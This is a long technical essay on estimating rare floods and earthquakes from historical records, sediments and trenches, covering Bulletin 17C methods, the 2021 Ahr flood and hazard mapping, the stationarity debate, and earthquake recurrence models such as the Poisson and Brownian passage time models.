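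The comparison has no practical use for a hydrologist, because 480 million days of rainfall would take 1.3 million years to collect. Counting is practical only where observations are easy to collect in large numbers, as in computer simulation or the testing of language models. Researchers have begun to make extreme value forecasts for language models.

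## Floods known from archives and sediments

Hydrologists can often extend a river's flood record to before measurements began. They use flood heights carved into walls, descriptions of damage in chronicles and newspapers, and the mud, gravel and scarred trees that floods left behind. They call a flood historical if people recorded it and a paleoflood if only physical traces remain. Most of these floods were large, so they provide information about the tail of the distribution that a few decades of measurements lack. This also makes them a biased sample, and an analyst who added them to the list of yearly maxima as ordinary entries would greatly overestimate how often large floods occur. The estimate also has to include the years in which nobody saw a flood worth recording.

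### Finding old floods

The simplest evidence is a mark on a bridge or building showing how high the water rose, which becomes useful once a surveyor has measured its elevation. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), known as Bulletin 17C, is the guideline that United States federal agencies use. In addition to such marks, it recommends old newspapers and the reports in which federal agencies asked Congress to pay for dams and levees, which describe past floods to justify the projects.

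In rocky canyons, floodwater slows at the mouths of tributaries and in rock shelters, where it drops sand and silt. The water stood at least as high as the top of each layer of these slackwater deposits, and a stack of layers can record several floods. Because a canyon's shape changes little, the deposits give comparatively precise water levels. Radiocarbon dating determines their age to within about 40 years. Gravel bars and lines of silt or erosion on the canyon walls also show how high the water came.

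Debris carried by a flood scars trees, and counting the rings grown since then dates the flood to the year, sometimes to within several weeks. A flood may also tip a tree over without killing it, and new stems then grow straight up from the leaning trunk. Such evidence often shows only that a flood exceeded some level, not by how much.

Lowland rivers can leave records of floods in oxbow lakes, which form when a meandering river cuts off a bend. Reinders and Muñoz (2021), in *Improvements to Flood Frequency Analysis on Alluvial Rivers Using Paleoflood Data*, describe how larger floods wash coarser grains into these lakes. Researchers fit a straight line between the grain size of recent layers and the flood discharges measured at a nearby gauge, then use it to estimate the discharge of older floods. One lake can record more than 20 floods, with errors of 10% to 30% in each estimated discharge.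 Because the lakes fill with sediment, their records span only centuries to millennia.

### From water height to discharge

Frequency estimates use discharge, the volume of water passing each second, because the height of a flood depends on the shape of the channel at that place and time. Gauges measure height, which hydrologists convert to discharge with a rating curve, a relation fitted to occasional direct measurements of the flow. The largest floods usually far exceed those measurements. England and colleagues warn of significant errors when a discharge is more than twice the largest measured directly.

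For a flood without a gauge, hydrologists commonly survey the channel and the slope between high-water marks, then apply a formula such as Manning's equation:

Q = (1/n) A R^(2/3) S^(1/2).

Here Q is the discharge in cubic metres per second, A the cross-sectional area of the flow, R that area divided by the length of the wetted bed and banks, and S the slope. The roughness n describes how much the bed and vegetation slow the water, and its value is largely a matter of judgment. Raising n from 0.03 to 0.04 lowers the discharge by a quarter. In a wide channel, discharge grows with roughly the 5/3 power of depth, so a 10% error in depth becomes a 17% error in discharge.

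Good direct measurements are accurate to about 5%. For the largest floods, England and colleagues give errors above 25% in many cases and above 100% on steep streams. The biggest source of error is often the riverbed, which a flood can dig out at its height and refill as the water falls. A later survey then measures a different channel from the one that carried the flood. In mountains, estimates from such surveys are usually too high.

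### Perception thresholds

To use old floods without bias, an analyst has to know which floods would have gone unrecorded. The perception threshold for a year is the size of the smallest flood that would have left evidence known today. It is usually higher for earlier years. A newly founded village might have recorded only a catastrophe, whereas a town with a newspaper would have recorded any flood that reached the main street.

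Bulletin 17C describes each year of the record with a flow interval and perception thresholds. The flow interval gives the possible sizes of that year's largest flood. The perception thresholds give the range of flood sizes that people would have recorded or sediments preserved, whether or not any such flood occurred. The flow interval is effectively a single number for a gauged year and may be a wide range for an old flood. For a year without a recorded flood, it runs from zero to the lower perception threshold, which makes the year a censored observation. A year with no information does not affect the estimate.

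The flood record for the Arkansas River at Pueblo, Colorado, requires several thresholds. From 1860 to 1892, the threshold was about 1,130 cubic metres per second. Measurements then cover most years until 1975, when a new dam ended the natural record. Reservoir data show that later floods stayed below about 570 cubic metres per second. The analysis treats the large floods of 1864, 1893, 1894 and 1921 as ranges of flow.

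Evidence from before the gauge record can lower the estimated frequency of a flood as well as raise it. In June 1965, Plum Creek in Colorado reached about 4,360 cubic metres per second, 35 times the second-largest flood in its 48-year gauge record. Geological and historical evidence suggests that it may have been the largest in over 900 years. An analyst can then treat it as the largest flood in 900 years instead of 48.

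### Combining old floods with a gauge record

Once the thresholds are set, the likelihood measures how probable any proposed curve makes the whole record. Suppose a gauge measured yearly maxima x₁ to x_n. In the h years before that, k floods exceeded the perception threshold X₀ and had sizes y₁ to y_k. Let F(x) be the chance that a year's largest flood is at most x, and f(x) the corresponding probability density. For a curve with parameters θ, the likelihood is

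L(θ) = [∏ f(x_i)] × [h!/(k!(h − k)!)] × F(X₀)^(h−k) × [∏ f(y_j)].

The first product runs over the n gauged years and the last over the k old floods. F(X₀)^(h−k) is the probability that the other h−k years all stayed below the threshold. The term with factorials is the number of ways to place k floods among h years and does not affect which curve fits best.

On the Big Sandy River at Bruceton, Tennessee, three floods exceeded about 510 cubic metres per second between 1895 and 1929, before the gauge record began. Here h is 35 and k is 3, so the likelihood contains the factor F(510)^32. The count alone gives an estimate of 3/35, or 8.6%, for the yearly probability of exceeding the threshold. The sizes of the three floods help to estimate how quickly the tail declines above the threshold.

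The formula can also use less precise evidence. A tree scar that shows only that a flood exceeded X₀ contributes 1 − F(X₀) in place of f(y), and a flood known only to lie between a and b contributes F(b) − F(a). For floods with uncertain discharges, the analyst can average the density over the values that the evidence allows. *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021) accounts for measurement error in this kind of likelihood for the Arkansas River at Pueblo Dam, where the ages and sizes of the paleofloods are uncertain.

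Starting the historical period with the first flood in an archive also makes its length, h, too short and floods appear too frequent, because it leaves out earlier years without a major flood when people may already have lived beside the river. That first flood is often the oldest thing anyone knows about the river, but England and colleagues recommend starting from independent evidence instead, such as the date when people settled along the river or the age of a river terrace.

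### Bulletin 17C and the Expected Moments Algorithm

United States agencies have had a common method for estimating flood frequency since 1967. It assumes that the logarithms of yearly peak discharges follow a Pearson type III distribution, a three-parameter curve that can lean to either side. Instead of maximizing the likelihood, it matches the curve to three summary numbers, or moments: the mean μ, the standard deviation σ and the skewness γ, which measures how lopsided the values are. The curve's shape, scale and location then follow from

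α = 4/γ², β = ±σ/√α and τ = μ − αβ,

where β takes the sign of γ. A negative skewness gives the curve an upper bound.

Moments are hard to calculate when some floods are known only to have been below a certain size, such as 500. Bulletin 17B, in force from the early 1980s until 2018, accounted for unrecorded years by giving extra weight to the ordinary floods in the gauge record. If a river had 50 gauged years and 150 earlier years with no flood above the threshold, each ordinary gauged flood counted about four times. This treats the ordinary floods of the historical period as repeats of the gauged ones. The method also cannot use a flood known only to have exceeded a level or to lie within a range.

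The Expected Moments Algorithm, which Bulletin 17C adopted, replaces those copies with calculated averages:

1. Calculate the three moments from the measured floods and fit a first curve.
2. For each censored year, use this curve to calculate the average contribution to each moment over all the flood sizes that the evidence allows.
3. Add these contributions to those of the measured floods, recalculate the moments and fit a new curve.
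4. Repeat the second and third steps until the moments stop changing.

Suppose the current curve has no skewness, with a mean logarithm of 2.00 (a flood of 100 cubic metres per second) and a standard deviation of 0.30. If a year's flood is known only to have stayed below a logarithm of 2.60, or about 400 cubic metres per second, its expected logarithm under that curve is 1.98, slightly below the mean. One such year has little effect on the fit, but 200 of them strongly constrain how often the curve can exceed 400 cubic metres per second. The algorithm also calculates the average squared and cubed deviations, which determine the spread and the skewness.

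The same procedure keeps very small floods from distorting the tail. Orestimba Creek in California did not flow in 12 of 82 years. Such years reveal little about large floods but strongly affect a curve fitted to logarithms. Bulletin 17C uses a statistical test to find unusually low values and treats them as censored. At Orestimba Creek, it retains only the information that these values were below about 22 cubic metres per second. Skewness is hard to estimate from one river, so the method also combines the local value with a regional one.

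### How much old floods improve the estimates

Simulations can test the methods because the true flood frequencies are known. England, Salas and Jarrett (2003), in *Comparisons of two moments‐based estimators that utilize historical and paleoflood data*, generated artificial gauge records and old floods, then applied both the Expected Moments Algorithm (EMA) and the Bulletin 17B weighting. Adding old floods significantly reduced the errors compared with using gauge data alone. EMA did significantly better than Bulletin 17B in nearly all cases, especially with a single large old flood or when estimating the 500-year flood or rarer ones. Bulletin 17B matched EMA for the 100-year flood in a few cases, but did not make full use of historical periods longer than 200 years. EMA also did better when the artificial floods came from a GEV distribution instead of the one it assumes.

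*Data-based comparisons of moments estimators using historical and paleoflood data* (England, Jarrett and Salas, 2003) tested the new algorithm on records from 36 sites in the United States, Argentina, Britain and China. At the 25 sites where both methods could be used, the new algorithm fitted the data at least as well as the old weighting. The old weighting could not handle the other 11 sites, which had several thresholds or floods of unknown size, but the new algorithm performed satisfactorily there. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the true flood frequencies of real rivers are unknown and a curve that fits the known floods may still predict future ones poorly. The main practical gain is that agencies can now use evidence they previously had to leave out.

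Reinders and Muñoz used simulations to study how many old floods an analyst needs. Adding the six largest floods from a 300-year period to 20 years of measurements reduced the typical error in the estimated 100-year flood by 75%, compared with 60% for 40 years of measurements and 45% for 100 years. Adding more than ten old floods hardly improved the estimate further. Most of the gain came from a better estimate of the shape parameter, which explains why old floods help most with the rarest events.

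Unless the gauge record was very short, these gains disappeared when random errors in the discharges had a standard deviation above 20%, and old floods sometimes made the 100-year estimate worse. Adding more old floods did not help, because their errors accumulated. With 80 years of gauge data, adding two old floods with 20% errors gave a worse estimate than the gauge data alone, and adding eight doubled the error. Earlier simulations that Reinders and Muñoz cite found little harm from errors of 30%, but that figure covered two standard deviations, so one standard deviation was 15% and the results are consistent. Errors in dates mattered much less. A dating error of 40 years changed the uncertainty of the 100-year flood by less than 2%.

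Their likelihood treated each estimated discharge as exact, which partly explains the harm. A likelihood that accounted for errors in the estimates would give less influence to floods with uncertain discharges, but it could not correct a roughness value that makes the estimate for every old flood too large.

### The Ahr before and after 2021

Vorogushyn and colleagues fitted a curve to the 74 measured years at Altenahr. It matched those years very well, and there was no reason for concern from these data alone. The shape parameter was 0.06, which gives a nearly exponential tail, and the estimated 1,000-year flood was 322 cubic metres per second. The largest flood measured before 2021 was 236 cubic metres per second.

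But in 2014 the geographers Roggenkamp and Herget had published reconstructions of five older floods. They used flood marks and historical cross-sections of the valley, and varied the roughness to obtain a range for each flood. The flood of July 1804 was about 1,090 cubic metres per second (range 850 to 1,440), and that of June 1910 about 500 (range 410 to 630). The floods of 1888, 1918 and 1920 were between 170 and 280. If every value in the range for 1804 is equally likely, its standard deviation is about 16%, a little below the level at which Reinders and Muñoz found that old floods stop helping.

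Vorogushyn and colleagues combined these floods with the measurements by resampling. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew a size for every old flood from its range and used the smallest of the five as the perception threshold. They then filled the unrecorded years with randomly drawn measured floods below that threshold and fitted a new GEV distribution. Like the Bulletin 17B weighting, this method assumes that unrecorded years resembled gauged ones.

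They also corrected for a record that begins with a flood. If L years separate the oldest flood from the first measurement, the gauge record lasts N years, and k floods in the two periods together exceed the threshold, the historical period becomes

M = L + (L + N − 1)/k.

The added term is roughly the average gap between floods above the threshold. The reasoning is that a quiet period must have preceded the first known flood, and an average gap is a sensible guess at its length. For the Ahr, L is 142 and N is 74. If k is 5, the correction adds 43 years. Across the repetitions, the complete record ranged from 228 to 260 years. The results changed greatly:

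| | Measurements only | With floods since 1804 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100-year flood (m³/s) | 227 | 315 (269–365) |
| 1,000-year flood (m³/s) | 322 | 609 (465–795) |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | about 8,600 years (2,600–58,700) |

Including five floods that no gauge had measured reduced the estimated return period by a factor of more than 10,000. The estimate of the 100-year flood rose by only about 40%, because that level is much closer to the data.

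*A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Ahr also had large floods in 1818 and 1848, for which nobody has reconstructed a discharge. The resampling filled both years with ordinary floods, so the calculation understated the frequency of large floods if the 1818 or 1848 flood exceeded the threshold. Documents mention more than 70 floods on the Ahr since 1500, including a large one in 1601, so historians could probably extend the record much further.

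### Why 8,600 years may still be far too long

The 2021 flood prompted the study, so a fairer test leaves it out and calculates the chance of an equally large flood in the 217 years before it. With a return period of 8,600 years, that chance is 2.5%, yet such a flood occurred in 1804. A single coincidence does not prove the estimate wrong, but Vorogushyn and colleagues also found that the fitted curve passed well below the largest floods. The floods of 1804 and 1910 both fell outside its 90% range. The many small floods dominate the fit, and the curve cannot match both them and the few very large ones.

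The seasons suggest an explanation. Most of the Ahr's yearly maxima come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910 and 2021 all came in summer, as did the largest flood measured before 2021. Rare summer weather, or soils that shed water differently in extreme rain, may produce a separate population of floods. If winter and summer floods are independent, the chance that a whole year stays below a level x is

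F(x) = F_w(x) × F_s(x),

where F_w describes the largest winter flood and F_s the largest summer flood. For high levels, the yearly probabilities of the two kinds simply add together. Even if winter floods of 1,000 cubic metres per second are practically impossible, summer storms can make them fairly common.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous kind of summer storm strikes the valley once in 100 years on average, and that one in five of these storms raises the river above 1,000 cubic metres per second. The return period for that level is then 500 years. But 74 years of measurements could easily include none of these storms, and a curve fitted to those years would then describe only ordinary floods. The curve could fit the measurements well and still be no guide to the danger from these storms.

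Fitting two curves to the real data is difficult because the dangerous population contains so few floods. England and colleagues advise separating floods by their physical cause, as Californian hydrologists do with winter rain and spring snowmelt in the Sierra Nevada. They accept a split by calendar season only if the weather in the two seasons clearly differs. If there is no objective way to separate the floods, they advise treating them as one population. This stops analysts from inventing categories to suit the data, but on a river like the Ahr it could also leave the estimate far too low.

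Sediments provide a longer record. Leipzig University's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026) describes drill cores from the floodplain near Mayschoß, a village downstream of Altenahr. Besides the 2021 flood, the cores show at least three floods of comparable intensity in the past 1,500 years: those of 1804 and 1910, and a previously unknown one from around the end of the fifth century. Small and moderate floods left no detectable deposits, so the perception threshold is high.

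Three floods in 1,500 years give an estimated average of one every 500 years, with exact 95% limits of about 170 and 2,400 years. The estimate of 8,600 years is for a different size of flood. The researchers judged intensity from the sediment and counted the 1910 flood as comparable to the 2021 flood, although its reconstructed discharge was less than half as large. The return levels in the table above imply a return period of about 500 years for a flood the size of 1910's, so the sediments agree with the fitted curve at around 500 cubic metres per second. The evidence against the curve at 1,000 cubic metres per second still comes mainly from the 1804 flood, because the discharge of the fifth-century flood is unknown.

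The sediment record also has the weaknesses of other archives. It seems to begin with a flood, which makes floods look too frequent. The large flood of 1601 is not among those identified, so the record may also be incomplete, which would make floods look too rare.

Climate simulations provide evidence about the storm instead of the river. Ludwig and colleagues used about 12,500 simulated years of present-day weather to estimate the return period of the rain on 14 July 2021. An average of 78 millimetres fell in 24 hours over about 6,000 square kilometres around the Ahr and the neighbouring Erft. In the simulations, that much rain fell on an area of that size somewhere in central Germany once every 5 years on average. The average over a larger area of 30,000 square kilometres was 55 millimetres, which had a return period of 20 years. For the affected areas themselves, the return periods were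 between 100 and 200 years.

A storm with a return period of 100 to 200 years can cause a much rarer flood if its heaviest rain falls on one small catchment with wet soil. The simulations cannot show how often this happens, because they used a 25-kilometre grid and the catchment above Altenahr is little larger than one cell. But they help explain the flood by showing that storms of this kind were well within what the region's weather can produce, even though the Ahr valley had not had one while the gauge was running.

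### What the official maps showed

German states publish maps for an extreme flood, which emergency services use to plan evacuations. The national rules did not specify how extreme that flood should be. Brandenburg used the 200-year flood, and Baden-Württemberg used one with a return period of about 1,000 years. For the Ahr, Rhineland-Palatinate multiplied the 100-year flood by 1.26. Vorogushyn and colleagues put the result at about 286 cubic metres per second if the 100-year flood is estimated from measurements alone. Three floods had exceeded that level in 218 years, including the 2021 flood.

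The official map showed relatively little flooding of built-up areas in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, the largest town in the lower valley. The 2021 flood covered much more. Of the 134 people who died, 69 had lived in the town.

Vorogushyn and colleagues then simulated two other floods, their revised 1,000-year flood of 609 cubic metres per second and one with the peak of 1804. Both covered far more of the valley than the official map showed. The simulated 1804 flood did not reach quite as far as the real one in 2021, largely because the model did not include the debris that blocked bridges and raised the water. The rating curve used for that simulation was also based on measurements from 2016 to 2019, when the largest flow was less than a quarter of the simulated one.

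This comparison is more useful than any of the return periods. The 1804 flood could have been mapped without extrapolating the tail of a distribution, and its discharge had been in print for seven years. Since 2012, national technical guidance had recommended using historical floods, but the rules for hazard maps did not require it. Vorogushyn and colleagues recommend basing the extreme map on roughly the 1,000-year flood and adding the outline of the largest reliably documented flood, though they do not claim that better maps would have changed the outcome.

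Using floods from 1804 to 2021, the state has since raised its estimate of the 100-year flood at Altenahr from 241 to 434 cubic metres per second. This is well above the 315 that Vorogushyn and colleagues estimated, partly because they left out the 2021 flood. As on the Lune, including the flood that prompted the analysis raised the estimate.

### Rivers and climates that change

Old floods are useful only if the river that produced them still resembles the present one. Water managers throughout the developed world have designed their systems assuming stationarity, the idea that nature fluctuates "within an unchanging envelope of variability". In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that changes in climate and water are too large for this to remain the default assumption in assessing risk. If they are right, a longer archive may add floods from a climate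 that no longer exists.

Evidence from the Ahr supports part of this objection. Ludwig and colleagues simulated the July 2021 storm in warmer and colder conditions. Two degrees of further warming increased the rainfall by 18% and the flood peak by 39%. One degree of cooling, roughly a return to the pre-industrial climate, reduced them by 11% and 19%. They also cite an attribution study's estimate that 1.2 degrees of warming had made such rainfall 1.2 to 9 times as likely.

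People have also changed the valley. Railway builders in the 1880s added several bridges that narrow the path of a flood. At Dernau, the water in 2021 rose much higher than in 1804 although the discharge was similar. Converting old heights to discharges partly corrects for such changes, if the hydrologist uses the valley's shape at the time. The hydrologist still needs a model of the present valley to work out from the resulting frequency which houses are in danger.

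Several hydrologists replied that a changing record does not by itself refute stationarity. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, emphasize long-term persistence, the tendency of wet years to cluster over decades, and dry years likewise. A process can have fixed long-run properties and still rise for 50 years before falling again. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* similarly notes that local trends are common in long records but eventually reverse. An analyst who extended such a trend into the future would get both its direction and its size wrong.

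Persistence makes a short record less informative. Statisticians measure it with the Hurst coefficient H, which is 0.5 for independent years and approaches 1 as persistence grows. In a simple persistent process, the average of n years is about as precise as the average of n^(2−2H) independent years. If H is 0.8, a century of data estimates the long-run mean about as precisely as six independent years would. If floods are stationary but persistent, the case for using archives is therefore stronger, because archives can cover several wet and dry periods.

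Another reply is that more complicated models add uncertainty. To represent a changing river, an analyst might let the location parameter of the GEV distribution shift each year or depend on temperature. This adds parameters to a model whose three existing parameters are already hard to estimate. *Stationarity is undead* (2015) warns that the added uncertainty can cancel the benefit, and recommends keeping stationary models for practical design if the analyst properly assesses their uncertainty, including the effect of persistence. Lins and Cohn likewise suggest that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be preferable to a sophisticated one that may not be realistic.

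These replies are convincing where the only evidence of change is a trend in a short record, but less so where physics or engineering explains the change. Warmer air holds about 7% more moisture per degree, which is a reason to expect heavier storms even without a trend in 74 yearly floods. The method England and colleagues present in Bulletin 17C assumes that flood frequencies do not change, but they advise analysts to use parameters that vary over time if there is enough scientific evidence to quantify the effect of climate change. They did not evaluate any method for doing so, and they call the treatment of trends lasting several decades a seriously unresolved problem.

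On the Ahr, the missing floods affected the estimated return period far more than climate change did. Including them changed it by a factor of more than 10,000, whereas the attribution study's largest estimate for the effect of warming was a factor of 9. The 1804 flood happened in a colder climate, so the valley can have such floods without today's warming, though allowing for warming would shorten the return period further. Leipzig University reports no clear connection between the valley's severe floods and the climate history of central Europe, but a handful of floods is unlikely to be enough to show one.

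The lower Mississippi is a harder case because the federal government greatly expanded the levees and other works along the river after the flood of 1927. Of the 128 years of data from the gauge at Vicksburg, Reinders and Muñoz therefore used only the 41 years up to 1928, and added 45 floods from about 500 years of oxbow-lake sediments. This makes the record more consistent, but the estimate describes the river before most of its modern defences. To estimate how often the present river will flood, engineers also need a model of how the levees, dams and altered channel affect the flooding caused by the same rain.

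## Earthquakes dated from trenches and sediments

Large earthquakes on a single fault are commonly one to several centuries apart, but seismometers have operated for little more than a century. Paleoseismologists extend the record by finding and dating the traces that earlier earthquakes left in sediment. They usually want to know the recurrence interval, the time between two successive earthquakes on a fault or the average of such times.

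### How sediments record earthquakes

A large earthquake can break the ground along a fault, cutting every layer up to what was then the surface. Sediment that settles afterward covers the break and is not cut, so a geologist who digs a trench across the fault can place each earthquake in time between the youngest layer it cut and the oldest layer that covers the break. At Pallett Creek, on the San Andreas fault in southern California, a photograph published by USGS (2022) shows a dark organic layer that was the ground surface when the fault moved. The movement left a step, and the silt and sand that filled it are thicker on the lower side. Trenches mostly reveal earthquakes above magnitude 6, because smaller ones seldom leave a trace.

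In lakes, strong shaking sets off landslides on the underwater slopes. The stirred-up sediment settles as a turbidite, a layer with coarse grains at the bottom and fine ones at the top. Cores from two Chilean lakes contain traces of up to 35 earthquakes above magnitude 7.7 in 5,000 years, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Giant earthquakes*. Turbidites also form on the deep seafloor, where storms and floods can cause them as well as earthquakes.

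Unlike a trench, which records earthquakes only on the fault it crosses, lake sediment records earthquakes on any fault near enough to shake the lake. *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones* (Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a nearby earthquake must reach about magnitude 5.6 to be recorded in Lake Rara, western Nepal, and one 150 to 200 kilometres away must reach about 6.5.

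Marsh sediments also record earthquakes on coasts above subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. A great earthquake can lower the land by half a metre or more. Tidal mud then buries the marsh soil, and a tsunami may spread sand over it, as the Jogan tsunami of 869 did in north-eastern Japan. A core through such a marsh shows dark soils alternating with grey mud.

### Uncertain dates and doubtful events

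Radiocarbon dating gives the date a plant died, which may be long before the earthquake that buried it. Thirteen tsunamis left deposits in Bradley Lake, on the Oregon coast. *A maximum rupture model for the central and southern Cascadia subduction zone* (Nelson, DuRoss and colleagues, 2021) found that the needles, twigs and seeds in a single deposit varied widely in age, because forest litter collects along the shore for decades or centuries before a wave spreads it through the lake. The study therefore used the youngest age from each deposit instead of the average, which earlier studies had used.

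The resulting ranges can hide the pattern of the earthquakes. Parsons (2008), in *Monte Carlo method for determining earthquake recurrence parameters from short paleoseismic catalogs*, gives the dates of 11 earthquakes on the southern Hayward fault near San Francisco, the latest in 1868. His preferred intervals, each halfway between the shortest and the longest that the dating ranges allow, run from 130 to 290 years and look regular. But the last earthquake before 1868 could have happened any time from 1650 to 1790, and the one before that any time from 1530 to 1740, so the two could be 260 years apart or almost simultaneous. When Parsons drew dates at random from the ranges, many short intervals appeared, and the series looked much more like a Poisson process.

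The number of earthquakes is uncertain as well. Erosion and burrowing animals destroy evidence, and two earthquakes a few years apart can look like one if no sediment settled between them. Counting them as one makes the average interval too long and removes the short intervals that would reveal clustering. Geologists can also overcount by reading one earthquake as two or mistaking some other disturbance for an earthquake.

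Geologists had corrected for missed earthquakes for some time, but had rarely accounted for the chance that some inferred earthquakes were not real. McPhillips (2022), in *Revised earthquake recurrence intervals in California, USA*, did so with an event likelihood, the probability that the evidence represents one separate earthquake. He scored the evidence for 85 inferred earthquakes at eight sites and found an average likelihood of 0.85. He then revised the recurrence intervals at 38 sites in California, which lengthened them by 16% on average, roughly as expected from removing 15% of the earthquakes.

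The ranges widened much more than the averages. At Thousand Palms, near Palm Springs, the upper 97.5% limit on the recurrence interval rose from 455 to 1,431 years. The original trench study, *Timing of large earthquakes since A.D. 800 on the Mission Creek strand* (2002), had reported "four and probably five" ruptures in 1,200 years. If a site has five inferred earthquakes, each with a 0.85 likelihood of being real, the chance that all five are real is only 44%, and the chance that three or fewer are real is 16%. Three earthquakes have two intervals between them instead of four, so the average interval could double. Losing two earthquakes from a record of 15 would change the average far less.

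McPhillips nevertheless concludes that many applications can ignore event likelihoods, because their effect is small compared with the other uncertainties. He told Rochester (2022), in *Some California faults may have longer recurrence intervals than thought*, that this reassured him about earlier work. A 16% change is minor when a rate estimated from five earthquakes is uncertain by a factor of seven. It matters more for judging whether an unusually long quiet period, such as California's present one, could be due to chance.

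### From dates to a probability

The Poisson model needs only the average interval between earthquakes. It is memoryless, meaning that the chance of an earthquake does not depend on the time since the last one. This seems physically implausible for a single fault, since plate movement keeps straining the fault and an earthquake releases the strain. In renewal models, the chance depends on the time since the last earthquake but not on when earlier ones happened.

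A common choice is the Brownian passage time distribution. It describes a load that rises at a steady average rate, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a fixed level and an earthquake resets it. The probability density of an interval of length t is

f(t) = √[μ/(2πα²t³)] exp[−(t − μ)²/(2μα²t)].

Here μ is the mean interval, and α, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by μ. When α is near zero, the earthquakes occur at nearly regular intervals. The intervals of a Poisson process have a coefficient of variation of 1, but their distribution differs in shape from the Brownian one.

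If S(t) is the share of intervals longer than t, and t years have passed since the last earthquake, the chance of another in the next 30 years is

1 − S(t + 30)/S(t).

*A More Realistic Earthquake Probability Model Using Long-Term Fault Memory* (Neely, Salditch and colleagues, 2022) applies both models to Pallett Creek, where large earthquakes have occurred 135 years apart on average, with a coefficient of variation of 0.54. The last was in 1857, 165 years before 2022. Under the Poisson model, S(t) is e^(−t/135). The table also includes two other values of α with the same mean.

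| Model, with a mean of 135 years | Intervals over 165 years | Intervals over 195 years | Chance in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 29.5% | 23.6% | 20% |
| Brownian, α = 0.8 | 26.4% | 19.7% | 26% |
| Brownian, α = 0.54 | 26.1% | 16.8% | 36% |
| Brownian, α = 0.2 | 13.4% | 2.5% | 81% |

Neely and colleagues report 34% from their own Brownian fit, close to the 36% here. The order reverses just after an earthquake, when the Brownian model with α = 0.54 gives a 0.2% chance of another within 30 years, while the Poisson model still gives 20%.

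The coefficient of variation therefore matters as much as the choice of model, and short series constrain it poorly. Parsons cites an earlier finding that ten earthquakes narrow it only to between about 0.2 and 0.8. One interval at Pallett Creek lasted 304 years, which practically excludes a value of 0.2. That value would be harder to exclude on a fault with fewer dated earthquakes.

Neely and colleagues object to renewal models for two reasons. First, the modelled chance of an earthquake stops rising, or even falls, once the average interval has passed, although the strain keeps building. In the Brownian model, it settles at 1/(2μα²) per year, which gives about a 32% chance in 30 years at Pallett Creek. Second, renewal models assume that every earthquake resets the fault completely, whereas real earthquakes may release only part of the strain. The 1812 earthquake ended the 304-year gap,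 and the next came 45 years later.

In their alternative, the yearly chance of an earthquake rises by a fixed step each quiet year and drops by a fixed amount after an earthquake, not necessarily to zero. A long gap can then leave enough strain for two earthquakes in quick succession. The idea is plausible, but Pallett Creek alone is weak evidence for it. If the site's nine intervals were in random order, the shortest would directly follow the longest one time in nine.

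A trench may also be the wrong place to look for regularity in earthquakes. If ruptures can start and stop anywhere along a fault, the point where the trench is dug may break in only some of them. Field (2015) warns that the intervals between earthquakes at a trench then need not follow a renewal distribution, even if strain controls the fault as a whole.

### Averages from fewer than ten intervals

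Most trench sites in California have fewer than ten dated intervals. Parsons argues that average intervals calculated from so few tend to be too short, because earthquake intervals probably have a skewed distribution in which a few very long ones pull the mean above the median. A short series usually misses these long intervals, so earthquakes look more frequent, and the hazard higher, than they are. If a site has only one interval, there is a 50% chance that it is shorter than the median, which for an exponential distribution is only 69% of the mean.

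To test this, Parsons generated 100 artificial series of five earthquakes, with intervals drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 341 years, and gave each date an uncertainty of ±75 years. The mean intervals calculated from these series were too short by an average of 97 years (28%).

Skewness can explain only part of that error. The average of a fixed number of complete intervals, even a small number, is correct on average because occasional very long samples balance the many short ones. Its median is only 7% below the true mean for five exponential intervals. Parsons describes the sample average in this test as the observation period divided by the number of earthquakes. Five earthquakes enclose only four intervals, so if the period ran from the first earthquake to the last, dividing by five would alone make the result 20% too short.

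His warning about hazard still holds, for a related reason. The yearly rate is the reciprocal of the average interval, so underestimating the interval raises the rate by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the intervals are exponentially distributed, the estimated rate is too high by 25% on average with five intervals and by 11% with ten.

Parsons's own method starts from candidate distributions instead of the sample average:

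1. Choose a mean interval and, for the Brownian model, a coefficient of variation.
2. Generate 5 million artificial earthquake sequences from that distribution.
3. Count the sequences with exactly one earthquake in each dated window and none in between or since the last one.
4. Repeat for every reasonable combination, and compare the counts.

The combinations with the most matches are the most likely. This method uses the full dating ranges and the quiet years since the last earthquake, which the ordinary average leaves out. In the test with five earthquakes, the mean of the matching distributions was 6% too long and their median 8% too short. For the southern Hayward fault, the exponential version gave a mean interval of 189 years, with a 95% range of 90 to 340, compared with an ordinary average of 151. In the Brownian version, a coefficient of variation of 0.2 was about eight times as likely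 as 0.5.

Taking the mean of the matches amounts to a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior on the mean interval. That prior strongly influences the estimate at sites with only two earthquakes, where very long intervals also fit. The method fails at sites with many well-dated earthquakes because almost no random sequence matches all the windows.

The results can also depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Six earthquakes on the central Garlock fault span more than 6,000 years, with an average interval of 1,276 years. The exponential version gave 1,603 years and the Brownian version gave 729, which is hard to believe because it is little more than half the observed average.

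### Regular, random or clustered

Whether to use a renewal model depends on how regularly large earthquakes recur, and short records make them look more regular than they are. The coefficient of variation of the intervals in a Poisson process is 1, but estimates from only two intervals average 0.71, and about a third of them are below 0.5. The bias shrinks as intervals accumulate. An analyst who compares the coefficient from a short record with 1 will therefore find regularity too often.

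Williams, Davis and Goodwin (2019) allowed for this bias and for dating errors when they tested 31 published records in *Do Large Earthquakes Occur at Regular Intervals Through Time?* They called a record quasiperiodic, or roughly regular, if a random process had less than a 10% chance of producing it. Eighteen records (58%) passed. Only about three would have passed by chance if earthquakes on every fault occurred at random, so many faults must be more regular than a Poisson process. The other 13 records may come from faults where earthquakes are random, or may be too short to show regularity.

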